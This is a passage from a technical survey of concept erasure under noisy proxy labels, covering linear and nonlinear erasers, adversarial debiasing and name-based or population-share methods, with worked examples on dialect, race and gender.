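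$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)=0.75\,(0.4,\;0)+(0,\;0.15)=(0.3,\;0.15).$$

The eraser removes the direction (0.3, 0.15), which is the same as (2, 1). Each author's coordinates become

$$x_1'=0.2\,x_1-0.4\,x_2,\qquad x_2'=-0.4\,x_1+0.8\,x_2.$$

Both new coordinates have zero covariance with the dialect label, so a linear probe predicts that label no better than chance. Their covariances with race are 0.08 and −0.16, a vector of length 0.18. The length was 0.40 before erasure, so 45% of the covariance with race remains. If the coordinates are normally distributed within each group, the accuracy of the best linear probe for race falls from 91% to 65%, where chance is 50%.

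The erasure also removes 20% of the second coordinate's variance and mixes part of the first coordinate into it. A classifier that uses only informality could not have predicted race before the erasure, but now it can do so with 65% accuracy. Because x₂′ falls as x₁ rises, the classifier would also rate Black authors as less informal than white authors who write in the same way. Anyone using that classifier would have been better off without the eraser. Similar mixing can occur even with correct labels when the concept correlates with the task.

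The remaining share depends on the ratio t between the proxy's covariance off the concept's direction and its covariance along it:

$$\text{share of covariance left}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}.$$

In the example, t is 0.5. If t were 0.1, 10% of the covariance would remain, and if it were 1, 71% would. Extra proxy labels don't help, because they only estimate the wrong direction more precisely. Random errors are harmless on their own, but when other errors depend on features, random errors increase t by shrinking the covariance along the concept's direction. If the error rates in the example rose from 12.5% to 25% while the effect of informality stayed the same, t would be 0.75, and 60% of the covariance would remain.

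Some feature-dependent errors do no damage. Annotators often mislabel borderline cases, and these errors may depend on X only through the first coordinate. If the other coordinates are independent of the first within each class, the extra term points along the concept's own direction, and the eraser stays the same. So a probe that can predict the proxy's errors is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the eraser is wrong, because it also matters which features the errors follow.

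The same extra term appears in work on measuring discrimination. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, consider an auditor who lacks people's race but has a probability p for each person, calculated for example from surname and address. If f is the outcome being audited, such as whether a model makes a positive prediction, and the auditor regresses f on p, then in a large sample

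$$\text{measured disparity}=\text{true disparity}+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,p\mid Z)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

Researchers can determine the sign of the covariance from a small set of people whose race is known. The sign shows whether the measured disparity is too high or too low. On voting data, combining the measured disparity with a second estimate that can err in the opposite direction gave bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

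For an eraser, the extra term has one entry for every coordinate of X, so knowing its sign is not enough. A few hundred true labels are too few to estimate 768 entries well, but they can be used to test a single suspected feature. In the example, this would mean scoring each tweet for informality and computing, separately for Black and white authors, how that score covaries with the dialect label.

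Errors of this sort may affect published results. Belrose and colleagues (*LEACE*) erased part of speech from LLaMA using labels from spaCy's automatic tagger. A tagger's mistakes depend on the surrounding words, so the eraser may also have removed some information about context. We don't know how much, because the text had no hand-made tags to compare with.

Training data dominated by one topic can pull a language model's concept direction toward that topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sorted examples of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, into five topics and built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The steering vector, computed as the concept's mean minus the average of all the class means, had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction. An eraser that projected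 out this vector would mostly remove topic.

The steering score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306 with unbalanced ones, and explicitly removing the topic direction brought it back to 0.583. The labels in this experiment were correct, but the geometry is the same as with wrong labels, because the lopsided sampling made the label covary with topic. Xenos and colleagues also raised the score to 0.543 without topic labels, by keeping only directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. They tested this method for steering, where a vector that misses part of the concept can still work, but an eraser has to remove the whole concept.

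Anderson and colleagues found a similar rotation when they replaced some of their training pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. The steering vector turned towards that behaviour, whereas swapping labels had hardly turned it. The robust average helped when the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions. When they mixed power-seeking examples into data for wealth seeking, a closely related behaviour, the robust average treated the correct examples as outliers and turned the vector further the wrong way. Discarding outliers is therefore a poor remedy when a proxy's errors resemble the concept.

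### Gender in debiased word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) documented a case in which the concept stayed readable after the proxy became unreadable. They examined two sets of word vectors whose makers had tried to remove gender bias. Both makers measured a word's bias by its projection on the direction from "she" to "he". Hard-Debiased consists of existing vectors with the projection on a gender direction set to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". GN-GloVe consists of newly trained vectors that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which a user can then drop. By the makers' own measure, both methods removed most of the bias.

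Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and ranked the rest by their projection onto the he–she direction in the original vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they correlated each word's original bias with the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally been male-biased.

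| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine" it. They point out that a résumé classifier could still learn from such stereotyped words to favour men.

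The covariance condition explains why removing the direction was not enough. If the proxy is a score s = u·x, where u is the gender direction, then its covariance with the representation is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)=\Sigma_{XX}\,u,$$

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X. A linear eraser has to remove the direction Σ_XX u, whereas Hard-Debiased removed u. The two coincide only if the score is uncorrelated with everything at right angles to u. Suppose u is the first of two coordinates, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the projection on u vanish, but the second still has a covariance of 0.5 with the original score.

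The labels for the clusters and the classifier in these tests also came from the he–she projection, so the tests show that the original score could be recovered, but not necessarily that people's gender associations could be. A further test is more independent because it used first names such as Amy and Paul. In both sets of vectors, female names were still significantly closer than male names to family words relative to career words, and to arts words relative to mathematics or science words.

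INLP later did much better on most of these tests. Ravfogel and colleagues used the he–she direction only to assign labels, not as the direction to remove. After ten rounds, a linear classifier predicted the labels with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% when they instead removed ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man". After all 35 rounds, the overlap between clusters and gender had fallen from 100% (a perfect match) to 0.31%, and the associations with first names were no longer significant.

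The improvement came from fitting the eraser to labels, not from removing more directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with the same labels but projected out only the differences between the class means, which amounts to a single direction when there are two classes. This hid gender from linear classifiers as effectively as INLP did. A small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% after INLP. INLP had a larger effect on some of the name associations, but adding random projections to the class-mean method had the same effect.

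Across a list of professions, both erasers only slightly reduced the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours, from 0.852 to 0.734 with INLP and 0.745 with the mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues note that some of this correlation may not be gender bias, because "chemist" will always have other scientific words as neighbours, and many of those originally leaned male. Since the he–she direction supplied the labels for both fitting and testing, the high scores against linear classifiers don't show how much gender association is left. Measuring that would require a list of words that people had rated for gender without reference to the vectors.

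## Adversarial and nonlinear erasure against a proxy label

Linear erasers equalise the class means but can leave all other differences between the classes. Adversarial training and the newer nonlinear erasers aim to give the erased representation the same distribution in every class, so that no classifier could use it to predict the label. If the proxy label's noise is class-conditional, meaning its errors depend only on the true class, an eraser that achieves this also removes the concept. If the errors depend on features that stay in the representation, a stronger eraser removes the proxy label more thoroughly but may leave the concept readable.

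### Gradient reversal and the minimax objective

In adversarial training, an encoder computes a representation h from each input, and both the task classifier and the adversary use h to make predictions. Gradient reversal adds a layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer leaves h unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The adversary is therefore updated to improve its predictions, while the same gradient, reversed, moves the encoder in the direction that would make them worse. A larger λ gives erasure more weight relative to the task.

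For a two-valued proxy A, let D(h) be the probability that the adversary assigns to A = 1. Leaving out the task, training looks for

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\max_{D}\;\; E[\log D(h)\mid A=1]+E[\log(1-D(h))\mid A=0].$$

Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, derive the optimum from a standard result about adversarial training. Hold the encoder fixed. The best adversary then compares how common each h is under the two labels:

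$$D^*(h)=\frac{p(h\mid A=1)}{p(h\mid A=1)+p(h\mid A=0)}.$$

Substituting this adversary into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of h under the two labels. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the encoder minimizes the objective exactly when h has the same distribution under both labels. The best adversary then outputs ½ for every example.

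The result assumes an adversary that can represent any function. If the adversary is a linear classifier, the encoder only has to reach linear guardedness.

### When a noisy label is enough

Dai and Wang designed FairGNN to erase attributes that most people in a social network don't disclose. A graph neural network computes each person's representation from their own profile and those of their friends. An estimator network trains on a few hundred people who disclosed the attribute and predicts it for everyone else. The adversary trains on these predictions, which are the proxy A.

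Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- within each true class, A is independent of h;
- the share of people with Z = 1 differs between those labelled A = 1 and those labelled A = 0, as it will for any estimator that does better than chance.

If the encoder then reaches the optimum for the noisy label, h has the same distribution in both true classes. Any prediction computed from h is therefore equally common in both, a property called statistical parity.

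The proof begins by splitting the distribution of h under each proxy label into the two true classes. By the independence assumption, the proxy label tells us nothing more about h once the true class is known, so

$$p(h\mid A=a)=\sum_z p(h\mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid A=a).$$

Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of people with Z = 1 among those labelled 1 and 0. Subtracting the equation for A = 0 from the equation for A = 1 gives

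$$p(h\mid A=1)-p(h\mid A=0)=(q_1-q_0)\,\big[p(h\mid Z=1)-p(h\mid Z=0)\big].$$

At the optimum the left side is zero for every h. Since q₁ and q₀ differ, the bracket must be zero too.

In the invented dialect example, q₁ − q₀ is about 0.73, the factor by which random errors shrank the difference between the class means. The theorem extends that result from means to whole distributions. The subtraction step doesn't depend on the adversary, so the conclusion holds for any method that makes h independent of A. Dai and Wang prove it for two classes. With more than two, the same argument works if the matrix of probabilities P(Z = z | A = a) is invertible, which it isn't when the proxy merges classes.

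Tests of FairGNN used two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network. The task was to predict a user's field of work, and the attribute to remove was the user's region. Region labels were available for only 200 users. In the first sample, a standard graph network's rate of positive predictions differed by 9.9 percentage points between the two regions. FairGNN cut the difference to 0.9 points, while accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 70.0%.

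These tests used the users' true regions, so they are evidence that noisy labels can be good enough. A weaker estimator, with an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.80, gave only slightly less fair predictions. Training the adversary on the 200 true labels alone left a much larger difference.

However, the results concern predictions. Dai and Wang did not train an attacker to recover region from h, so region may still have been readable from it. Their adversary was a linear classifier, which could not have enforced the full independence that the theorem requires. They also penalized the covariance between the estimated region and the predictions, which directly reduces the measured difference.

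### Shared inputs and correlated errors

Dai and Wang defend the independence assumption on the grounds that the estimator and the encoder share no parameters. But both networks read the same profiles and friendships, so they will still tend to make the same errors.

Suppose a user's friends mostly live in the other region. The estimator and the encoder both combine information from these friends, so the estimator will probably assign the user to the wrong region, and h will probably resemble the representations of people who live there. Among users who truly live in one region, h then helps predict which ones the estimator mislabels, which the assumption rules out.

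The training objective also connects the two networks. As written, it adjusts the estimator's weights to reduce the covariance between the estimated region and the classifier's predictions. That covariance can fall because the predictions become fairer or because the estimates become worse. Freezing the estimator after its initial training would prevent the estimates from getting worse, but the networks would still share their inputs.

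On Pokec, the correlated errors may have done little damage. People whom the estimator wrongly assigns to the other region probably have representations h similar to those of its actual residents, so the errors depend on mostly the same features as the concept. In the linear case, errors that vary only along the concept's direction are harmless, but this result doesn't cover a proxy whose errors depend on income or writing style.

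The earlier probe test for feature-dependent errors can check this assumption if the probe takes h as input instead of X. The test has to be run after the encoder is trained, because the theorem applies to the final h. An encoder might discard the features that the errors depend on, in which case the assumption would hold for h even though it fails for X.

### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

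The theorem also requires training to reach the optimum, and Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that it can fall short. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. The adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training. The adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

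The attacker's accuracy was 64.5% without an adversary, so adversarial training removed some of the information. Making the adversary stronger helped only a little. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not reduce the leakage of race. Raising λ to 5 stopped the network from learning sentiment at all. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task.

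Information about the attribute survived even in the tweets the encoder trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across tasks and attributes. The encoder had therefore not simply hidden the attribute in its training tweets and failed to do so in new ones. A more likely reason is that the encoder is updated only against the adversary's current state, so training does not push it to remove features the adversary is not using at that moment.

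All the race figures measure a proxy, since the labels come from a model of dialect. Some of the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly had spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", which are evidence of dialect, while others had words such as "tan", a more direct clue to race. The 56.0% accuracy therefore shows how much information about dialect was left, and the accuracy for race itself could have been higher or lower.

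Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, revisited these experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They found that the attacker generalised poorly to new samples of the same kind and to text from other domains, as did an attacker trained on a network without adversarial training. They concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to the original sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

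The gender and age labels are a likely source of such correlations, because they cover only 436 people with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same people appear in the training and test data, an attacker can score well by recognising individual authors. The reply weakens the claim that the networks had retained general demographic information, but it doesn't make the adversary's own score a better measure of erasure, because the attacker beat the adversary on the same data.

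### Which examples the adversary sees

The choice of labelled examples also affects what adversarial training removes. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the Adult dataset of personal records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary was trained to predict gender on a separate sample of 500 to 4,000 people.

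If that sample includes people at both income levels, the encoder has to remove gender information from everyone's representations, and the predictions move towards statistical parity. If it includes only high earners, the encoder has to remove this information only from theirs. The classifier may then still predict high income more often for men overall, but it should identify high-earning men and women at the same rate, which closes the TPR gap. The experimental results were broadly consistent with this: samples of high earners were the most effective at equalising accuracy among high earners, and samples of low earners were the most effective among low earners.

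Men made up 67% of the dataset. An adversary trained on a sample with the same proportion had a weaker and less stable effect than one trained on equal numbers of men and women, but the balanced samples reduced accuracy at predicting income more.

Using a proxy can unintentionally determine which people the adversary is trained on. The Stack Exchange gender labels exist only for users whose display names match English and Welsh birth records. Training an adversary on those labels does not directly train the encoder to remove gender information for anyone else. If most of the labelled users also have high reputations, the adversary mainly enforces fairness among high-reputation users.

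Beutel and colleagues found that 500 labels, about 1.5% of the training data, were enough to improve fairness significantly. *Semi-FairVAE* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that an adversary trained on scarce labels is too weak to remove an attribute effectively, and the FairGNN test without an estimator also suggests this. These findings are compatible because a few hundred labels may shrink a gap in predictions, but hiding the attribute from every possible classifier is much harder.

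### The erasers of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to avoid the weak-adversary problem. Some replace the adversary with a statistic that is zero only when the erased representation is independent of the label. Others repeatedly train new probes and remove the information each one uses to predict the label.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses the simplest kind of edit, an orthogonal projection. LEOPARD searches for the projection that makes the classes' distributions as similar as possible, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD passes each point through a large set of nonlinear functions, determined by a kernel, and compares the class averages of the results. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

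LEOPARD's user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more information about the label, but also more unrelated information. LEOPARD assumes that all information about the concept lies in a linear subspace, and no theorem guarantees that a projection of the chosen size can bring MMD to zero. Because a small MMD can still leave the class means slightly apart, a second version applies a LEACE projection first.

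Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, trains a neural network to transform the representation. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the representation and nonlinear functions of the label. Earlier kernel methods applied a fixed nonlinear map and then a linear eraser, so an attacker who looked for nonlinear patterns in the mapped space could still recover the attribute. Obliviator instead minimises HSIC for the network's own output, alternating with a step that makes useful information prominent again without increasing the covariance with the label. It can also use task labels if they exist.

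The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues also penalises HSIC but preserves information differently. An encoder compresses X into a code h, and a decoder has to reconstruct X from h and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label, h doesn't need to contain it.

This method has the strongest theory. Simai and colleagues assume that X is determined by the concept and by other content that is independent of it. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and h is exactly independent of the concept, h keeps as much information about X as any erased representation can. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will meet these two conditions.

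They compared the two methods on BERT representations of the biographies and of DIAL tweets. The table shows approximate accuracies at similar levels of erasure. For the biographies, attackers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy in every row, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger class. For the tweets, the rate of each predicted sentiment differed by about 0.03 between the two dialect groups.

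| Method | Uses task labels | Profession accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional autoencoder | No | 74% | 69% |
| Obliviator | No | 56% | 60% |
| Obliviator | Yes | 61% | 67% |

On the biographies, the earlier erasers in the comparison, including LEOPARD, either reduced profession accuracy substantially more or left gender much easier to predict. Simai and colleagues report the run with the best trade-off out of five for each setting, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

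Other kinds of attacker recovered little more from the autoencoder's output. A support vector machine predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 56.8%. The largest leak was on the DIAL tweets when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The nearest-neighbour attacker reached 57.3% there, against a chance level of 50.1%.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the code and the label were independent on those tweets. The test never detected a dependence with samples of 1,000, but it did in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. The eraser had left a weak dependence that takes thousands of examples to detect, so the results at 1,000 did not prove independence.

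*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that real inputs produce representations in only a small part of the available space, and that moving a representation outside it damages other information. The method trains a small neural network to predict the label and finds, for each representation, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby representations of real inputs also vary, then moves the representation a short step along it. After every eight rounds, it trains a new network on the edited data. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances.

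Avitan and colleagues tested gender erasure on biographies encoded by 13 language models, allowing profession accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points. MANCE++ brought gender accuracy to within half a point of chance on 12 models, while Obliviator did so on none. With a 1-point limit, MANCE++ succeeded on 3. MANCE++ restricts its edits to natural directions, and similar edits without that restriction left 6 to 10 points of leakage across the study's wider set of language tests.

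These numbers are not directly comparable with Simai and colleagues' results. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 training examples per model and a smaller attacker, and they chose each method's best round using the same test data on which they report results. They did not test the DIAL labels, and they describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees. Still, in both studies an eraser could hide gender from ordinary neural networks with moderate side effects, which adversarial training could not do reliably in 2018.

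### Why a stronger eraser cannot correct its labels

All of these results measure whether an attacker can predict the label that the eraser was fitted on. Whether the concept is gone depends on the errors in that label. The covariance equation for linear erasers shows why, because it also holds for any score g(h) that an attacker might compute:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g(h),A)=(1-a-b)\,\mathrm{Cov}(g(h),Z)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g(h),A\mid Z)\big],$$

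where a and b are again the proxy's false positive and false negative rates. LEACE makes the left side zero for linear scores only, whereas a perfect nonlinear eraser makes it zero for every score. Under class-conditional noise the last term is zero, so every score also has zero covariance with Z, and h is independent of the concept. If the errors depend on features in h, what remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g(h),Z)=-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g(h),A\mid Z)\big]}{1-a-b}.$$

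A stronger eraser does not force the right side to zero. An invented, deliberately extreme example shows how much such an eraser can leave. The example has 1,200 authors, half Black and half white. Half of the Black authors write African-American English, and everyone else writes Standard American English. After erasure, the representation keeps a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether the author mentions certain places.

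| Authors | Number | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Black, African-American English | 300 | 100 |
| Black, Standard American English | 300 | 300 |
| White, Standard American English | 600 | 0 |

The feature is present for a third of the authors in each dialect (100 of 300 and 300 of 900), so it is independent of the dialect label and no attacker can use it to predict dialect. But everyone who has the feature is Black. An attacker who guesses "Black" when it is present and "white" when it is absent is right for 1,000 of the 1,200 authors (83%).

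An eraser that preserves other information very well can make such leakage unavoidable. Suppose the original representation X identifies race with certainty, and a conditional autoencoder fitted on the dialect label produces a code that is independent of the label but determines X exactly when combined with it. The code and the label together must then carry the full 1 bit of information about race. Because a quarter of the authors write African-American English, the label carries only 0.81 bits of information, so the code must carry at least 0.19 bits about race.

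Class-conditional noise causes a milder problem for the same method. For a mislabelled author, the decoder receives the wrong class, so it can reconstruct X more accurately if h still contains the right one. The training objective's reconstruction term then conflicts with removing the concept from h, which need not happen with true labels. Simai and colleagues fitted and tested the method on the same labels, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

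Random label errors also shrink the statistics. Both MMD and HSIC depend on squared differences, so a 30% error rate in each of two equally large classes reduces squared MMD and HSIC to 0.4² = 16% of their values with true labels. The user would need to give erasure about six times as much weight to penalise the same dependence on the concept equally strongly.

### The cost of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure of a label A loses at least I(X;A), the information that X carries about it, according to the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues. When the representation determines the concept, this splits into two parts:

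$$I(X;A)=I(Z;A)+I(X;A\mid Z).$$

I(Z;A) is the information that the proxy and the concept share. I(X;A | Z) is the information in X about which members of a class receive which proxy label, and its loss is unintended. In the example with 1,200 authors, erasing dialect removes at least 0.81 bits of information, of which 0.31 concern race and 0.50 concern differences among Black authors. Race can still be readable from the representation even after this loss.

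When the noise is class-conditional, I(X;A | Z) is zero, but the bound for the proxy understates the information lost. Suppose there are two equally large classes, the proxy labels are wrong at random 30% of the time, and X identifies the true class with certainty. The proxy shares only 0.12 bits with the concept, so erasure appears to remove little information. But a representation that is independent of the proxy must also be independent of the concept, so erasure removes at least 1 bit. Losing more information than the proxy labels seem to justify therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the eraser has malfunctioned.

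### Choosing between linear and nonlinear erasure

- If the proxy's errors depend on features that remain after erasure, better labels are worth more than a stronger eraser. Extra strength will mainly remove more of what is specific to the proxy.
- A linear eraser is enough when the representation will only feed linear classifiers that the user controls. LEACE has an exact formula, gives a guarantee on the data it was fitted to, and involves no training that could stop early or become unstable.
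- A nonlinear eraser is worth its cost when other people will train their own classifiers on the representation, as when a company passes it on to customers. Across 39 tests on language models, Avitan and colleagues found that a small neural network still predicted the erased label about 19 points above chance after LEACE.
- If the edited vector has to go back into a running language model, the eraser must keep its dimensions and stay close to the original. LEACE, LEOPARD and MANCE keep the dimensions, but Obliviator may change them. The autoencoder's decoder can restore them, but its errors accumulate. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model at every generated word, the text became unusable, even when they reconstructed the state without changing the concept.
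- With few labels, start with the linear eraser, which only has to estimate class means. A nonlinear eraser has to learn the shape of each class's distribution and can more easily fit accidents of the sample.
- When a nonlinear eraser is justified, apply LEACE first, as MANCE++ and the second version of LEOPARD do. This removes the differences in means exactly on the fitting data and leaves the harder method to deal with the rest.
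- If the choice is still unclear, fit both kinds on the same proxy labels and attack both on the true-label sample. If the nonlinear eraser makes the proxy harder to predict but not the concept, the remaining leakage probably comes from the labels. The linear eraser is then the better choice if it preserves more of the task.

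## Erasing with names, profiles or population shares in place of individual labels

Every eraser described so far needs a label for each training example, even if some of the labels are wrong. Many organisations have only looser information, such as people's names, the share of women among their applicants, or the profiles that users write about themselves. Researchers have built debiasing methods using each of these, and the methods work in some settings. But a name or a profile contains much more information than the concept, and a population share doesn't show which people belong to the group.

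### Penalising correlation with a name

Anti-discrimination law limits the use of protected attributes in hiring and education, even for reducing bias. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) therefore trained occupation classifiers without those attributes and penalised predictions that correlated with people's names. They turned each name into a vector by averaging the word embeddings of the first and last name. These vectors reflect race, gender, age, nationality and religion, because word embeddings place names close together when they occur in similar contexts.

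Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, and n the person's name vector. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(p,\,n\mid Y=c)\big\rVert ,$$

where L is the ordinary classification loss, C is the set of occupations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The covariance is within each occupation, so the penalty pushes the classifier to recognise nurses equally well whatever their names are. This targets the TPR gap. It does not push the classifier to predict "nurse" equally often for men and women.

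A second version sorts the name vectors into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters' average values of p. It can reduce only the disparities between groups that the clusters separate. When Romanov and colleagues sorted the names in the biographies into 12 clusters, one contained mostly white women's names, one mostly white men's names and one mostly Asian names, but several were mixed.

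Both versions need names only during training. A woman named Alex can benefit too, although her name doesn't reveal her gender. But both versions change only the classifier, not its input, so someone else could still train a probe to predict gender from the same input.

The table shows results with λ = 2. The gaps are root mean squares over occupations, or over the two income levels for the Adult dataset, and the true positive rate is an average over the same classes.

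| Dataset | Penalty | True positive rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.795 | 0.299 | 0.120 |
| Adult | Clusters | 0.793 | 0.259 | 0.085 |
| Adult | Covariance | 0.790 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Biographies | None | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Biographies | Clusters | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Biographies | Covariance | 0.779 | 0.169 | 0.048 |

The method worked much better on Adult, but Adult contains no names. Romanov and colleagues invented them, drawing each one at random from names typical of the person's recorded race and gender. Within each of the four groups (g) formed by race and gender, the name is therefore independent of everything else in the record, which makes the noise class-conditional by construction. The covariance in the penalty then reduces to

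$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,n\mid Y)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid Y)\,\big(E[p\mid g,Y]-E[p\mid Y]\big)\,E[n\mid g].$$

Unless the four average name vectors lie in one plane, this is zero only if p has the same average in every group. Penalising the invented names is therefore nearly equivalent to penalising the true labels.

In the biographies, which have real names, the gender gap fell by only 2 to 5%, partly because the classifier overfit. For every occupation, it had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words, and with λ = 2 the gender gap on the training data was only 0.05. Romanov and colleagues also point out that the Adult records list race and gender explicitly, so a classifier trained on them can become fairer just by shrinking a few weights.

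The race results for the biographies are hard to interpret because the race labels used to measure the gap also came from names. Romanov and colleagues assigned each person a race at random, with a probability based on the share of white people among those with the same first name and among those with the same last name. A smaller gap therefore means the classifier treats typically white and typically non-white names more alike. A Black author with a typically white name probably counts as white in this test and also has a typically white name vector in training.

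Labels inferred from names are less reliable for some groups of people, so their errors are likely to depend on features. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that researchers who infer race or gender from names often neglect problems of validity and ethics. Three of its authors are trans and write that popular name-based methods probably can't interpret their names.

### Does a direction learned from names cover other signs of race?

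Names can also be used to find which directions to edit in a language model's activations. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, invented university applications that revealed race only through the applicant's name. They searched for a subspace of the activations where copying the values from one applicant to another changed the decision in the same way as swapping the names. A subspace with 500 of the 2,048 dimensions worked best. Replacing every applicant's values in that subspace with the average reduced the model's bias by 37–57%.

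The subspace from university admissions also reduced bias in hiring decisions, but it could fail when Nguyen and Tan changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race explicitly. The edit may therefore work only on race as signalled by a name.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, computed race and gender directions from short invented scenarios that signalled these attributes through names, pronouns or explicit statements. At every layer, they moved each activation along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. Before the edit, interview rates on realistic hiring prompts differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Afterwards, the difference was always below 2.5 points and typically below 1.

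In one test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal white ones. The edit significantly reduced the resulting bias, even though they had found the race direction using an entirely separate dataset. College names can also signal prestige or region, but they regard the edit's effect as their best evidence that the models were inferring race.

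The two studies differ in that Karvonen and Marks used larger models, such as Gemma-2 27B, edited every layer, and fitted their directions to several kinds of signal. The last of these is the easiest to copy. An eraser for race should be fitted to names, explicit statements and indirect clues, and the test should include a clue that was absent from the fitting data. Both studies judged success by the models' decisions, which can become fairer while race remains readable from the activations.

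### Guessing labels from population shares

An organisation may know that half its applicants are women without knowing which ones. AMSAL, the method that Shao and colleagues introduced in their 2023 work on unaligned attributes, guesses each person's group and fits an eraser to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Assign an attribute value to every input at random.
2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix between the representations and the assigned values, and find the directions of greatest covariance with a singular value decomposition, as SAL does with real labels.
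3. Give each input the value that best matches its position along those directions, while keeping each group's size within 20–30% of its known share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a hundred times.
5. Run the whole procedure from three random starts, keep the assignment with the greatest total covariance, and project away its directions (between two and six in the experiments).

The justification is that random guesses would rarely covary strongly with the representations in a large sample, so a strong covariance probably reflects something real. But it need not be the intended concept. Take two equal groups, coded a = 1 and a = −1, and centred representations. Ignoring the limits on group size, steps 2 and 3 look for

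$$\max_{u,\,a}\sum_i a_i\,(u\cdot x_i)=\max_u\sum_i |u\cdot x_i| ,$$

where u is a direction of length one. The equality holds because the best guess for each input is the sign of its projection on u. Gender doesn't appear on the right-hand side. AMSAL finds the direction along which the representations are most spread out, and the known shares only rule out splits of the wrong size.

The result on the biographies depended on the encoder. The next table compares BERT with FastText, an older method that uses a separate vector for each word. Each cell gives the accuracy at predicting professions, followed by the TPR gap.

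| Encoder | Source of gender labels | After SAL | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (0.79, 0.20 before erasure) | AMSAL's guesses | 0.79, 0.18 | 0.67, 0.09 |
| BERT | Reference labels | 0.79, 0.18 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| FastText (0.77, 0.20 before erasure) | AMSAL's guesses | 0.74, 0.17 | 0.73, 0.21 |
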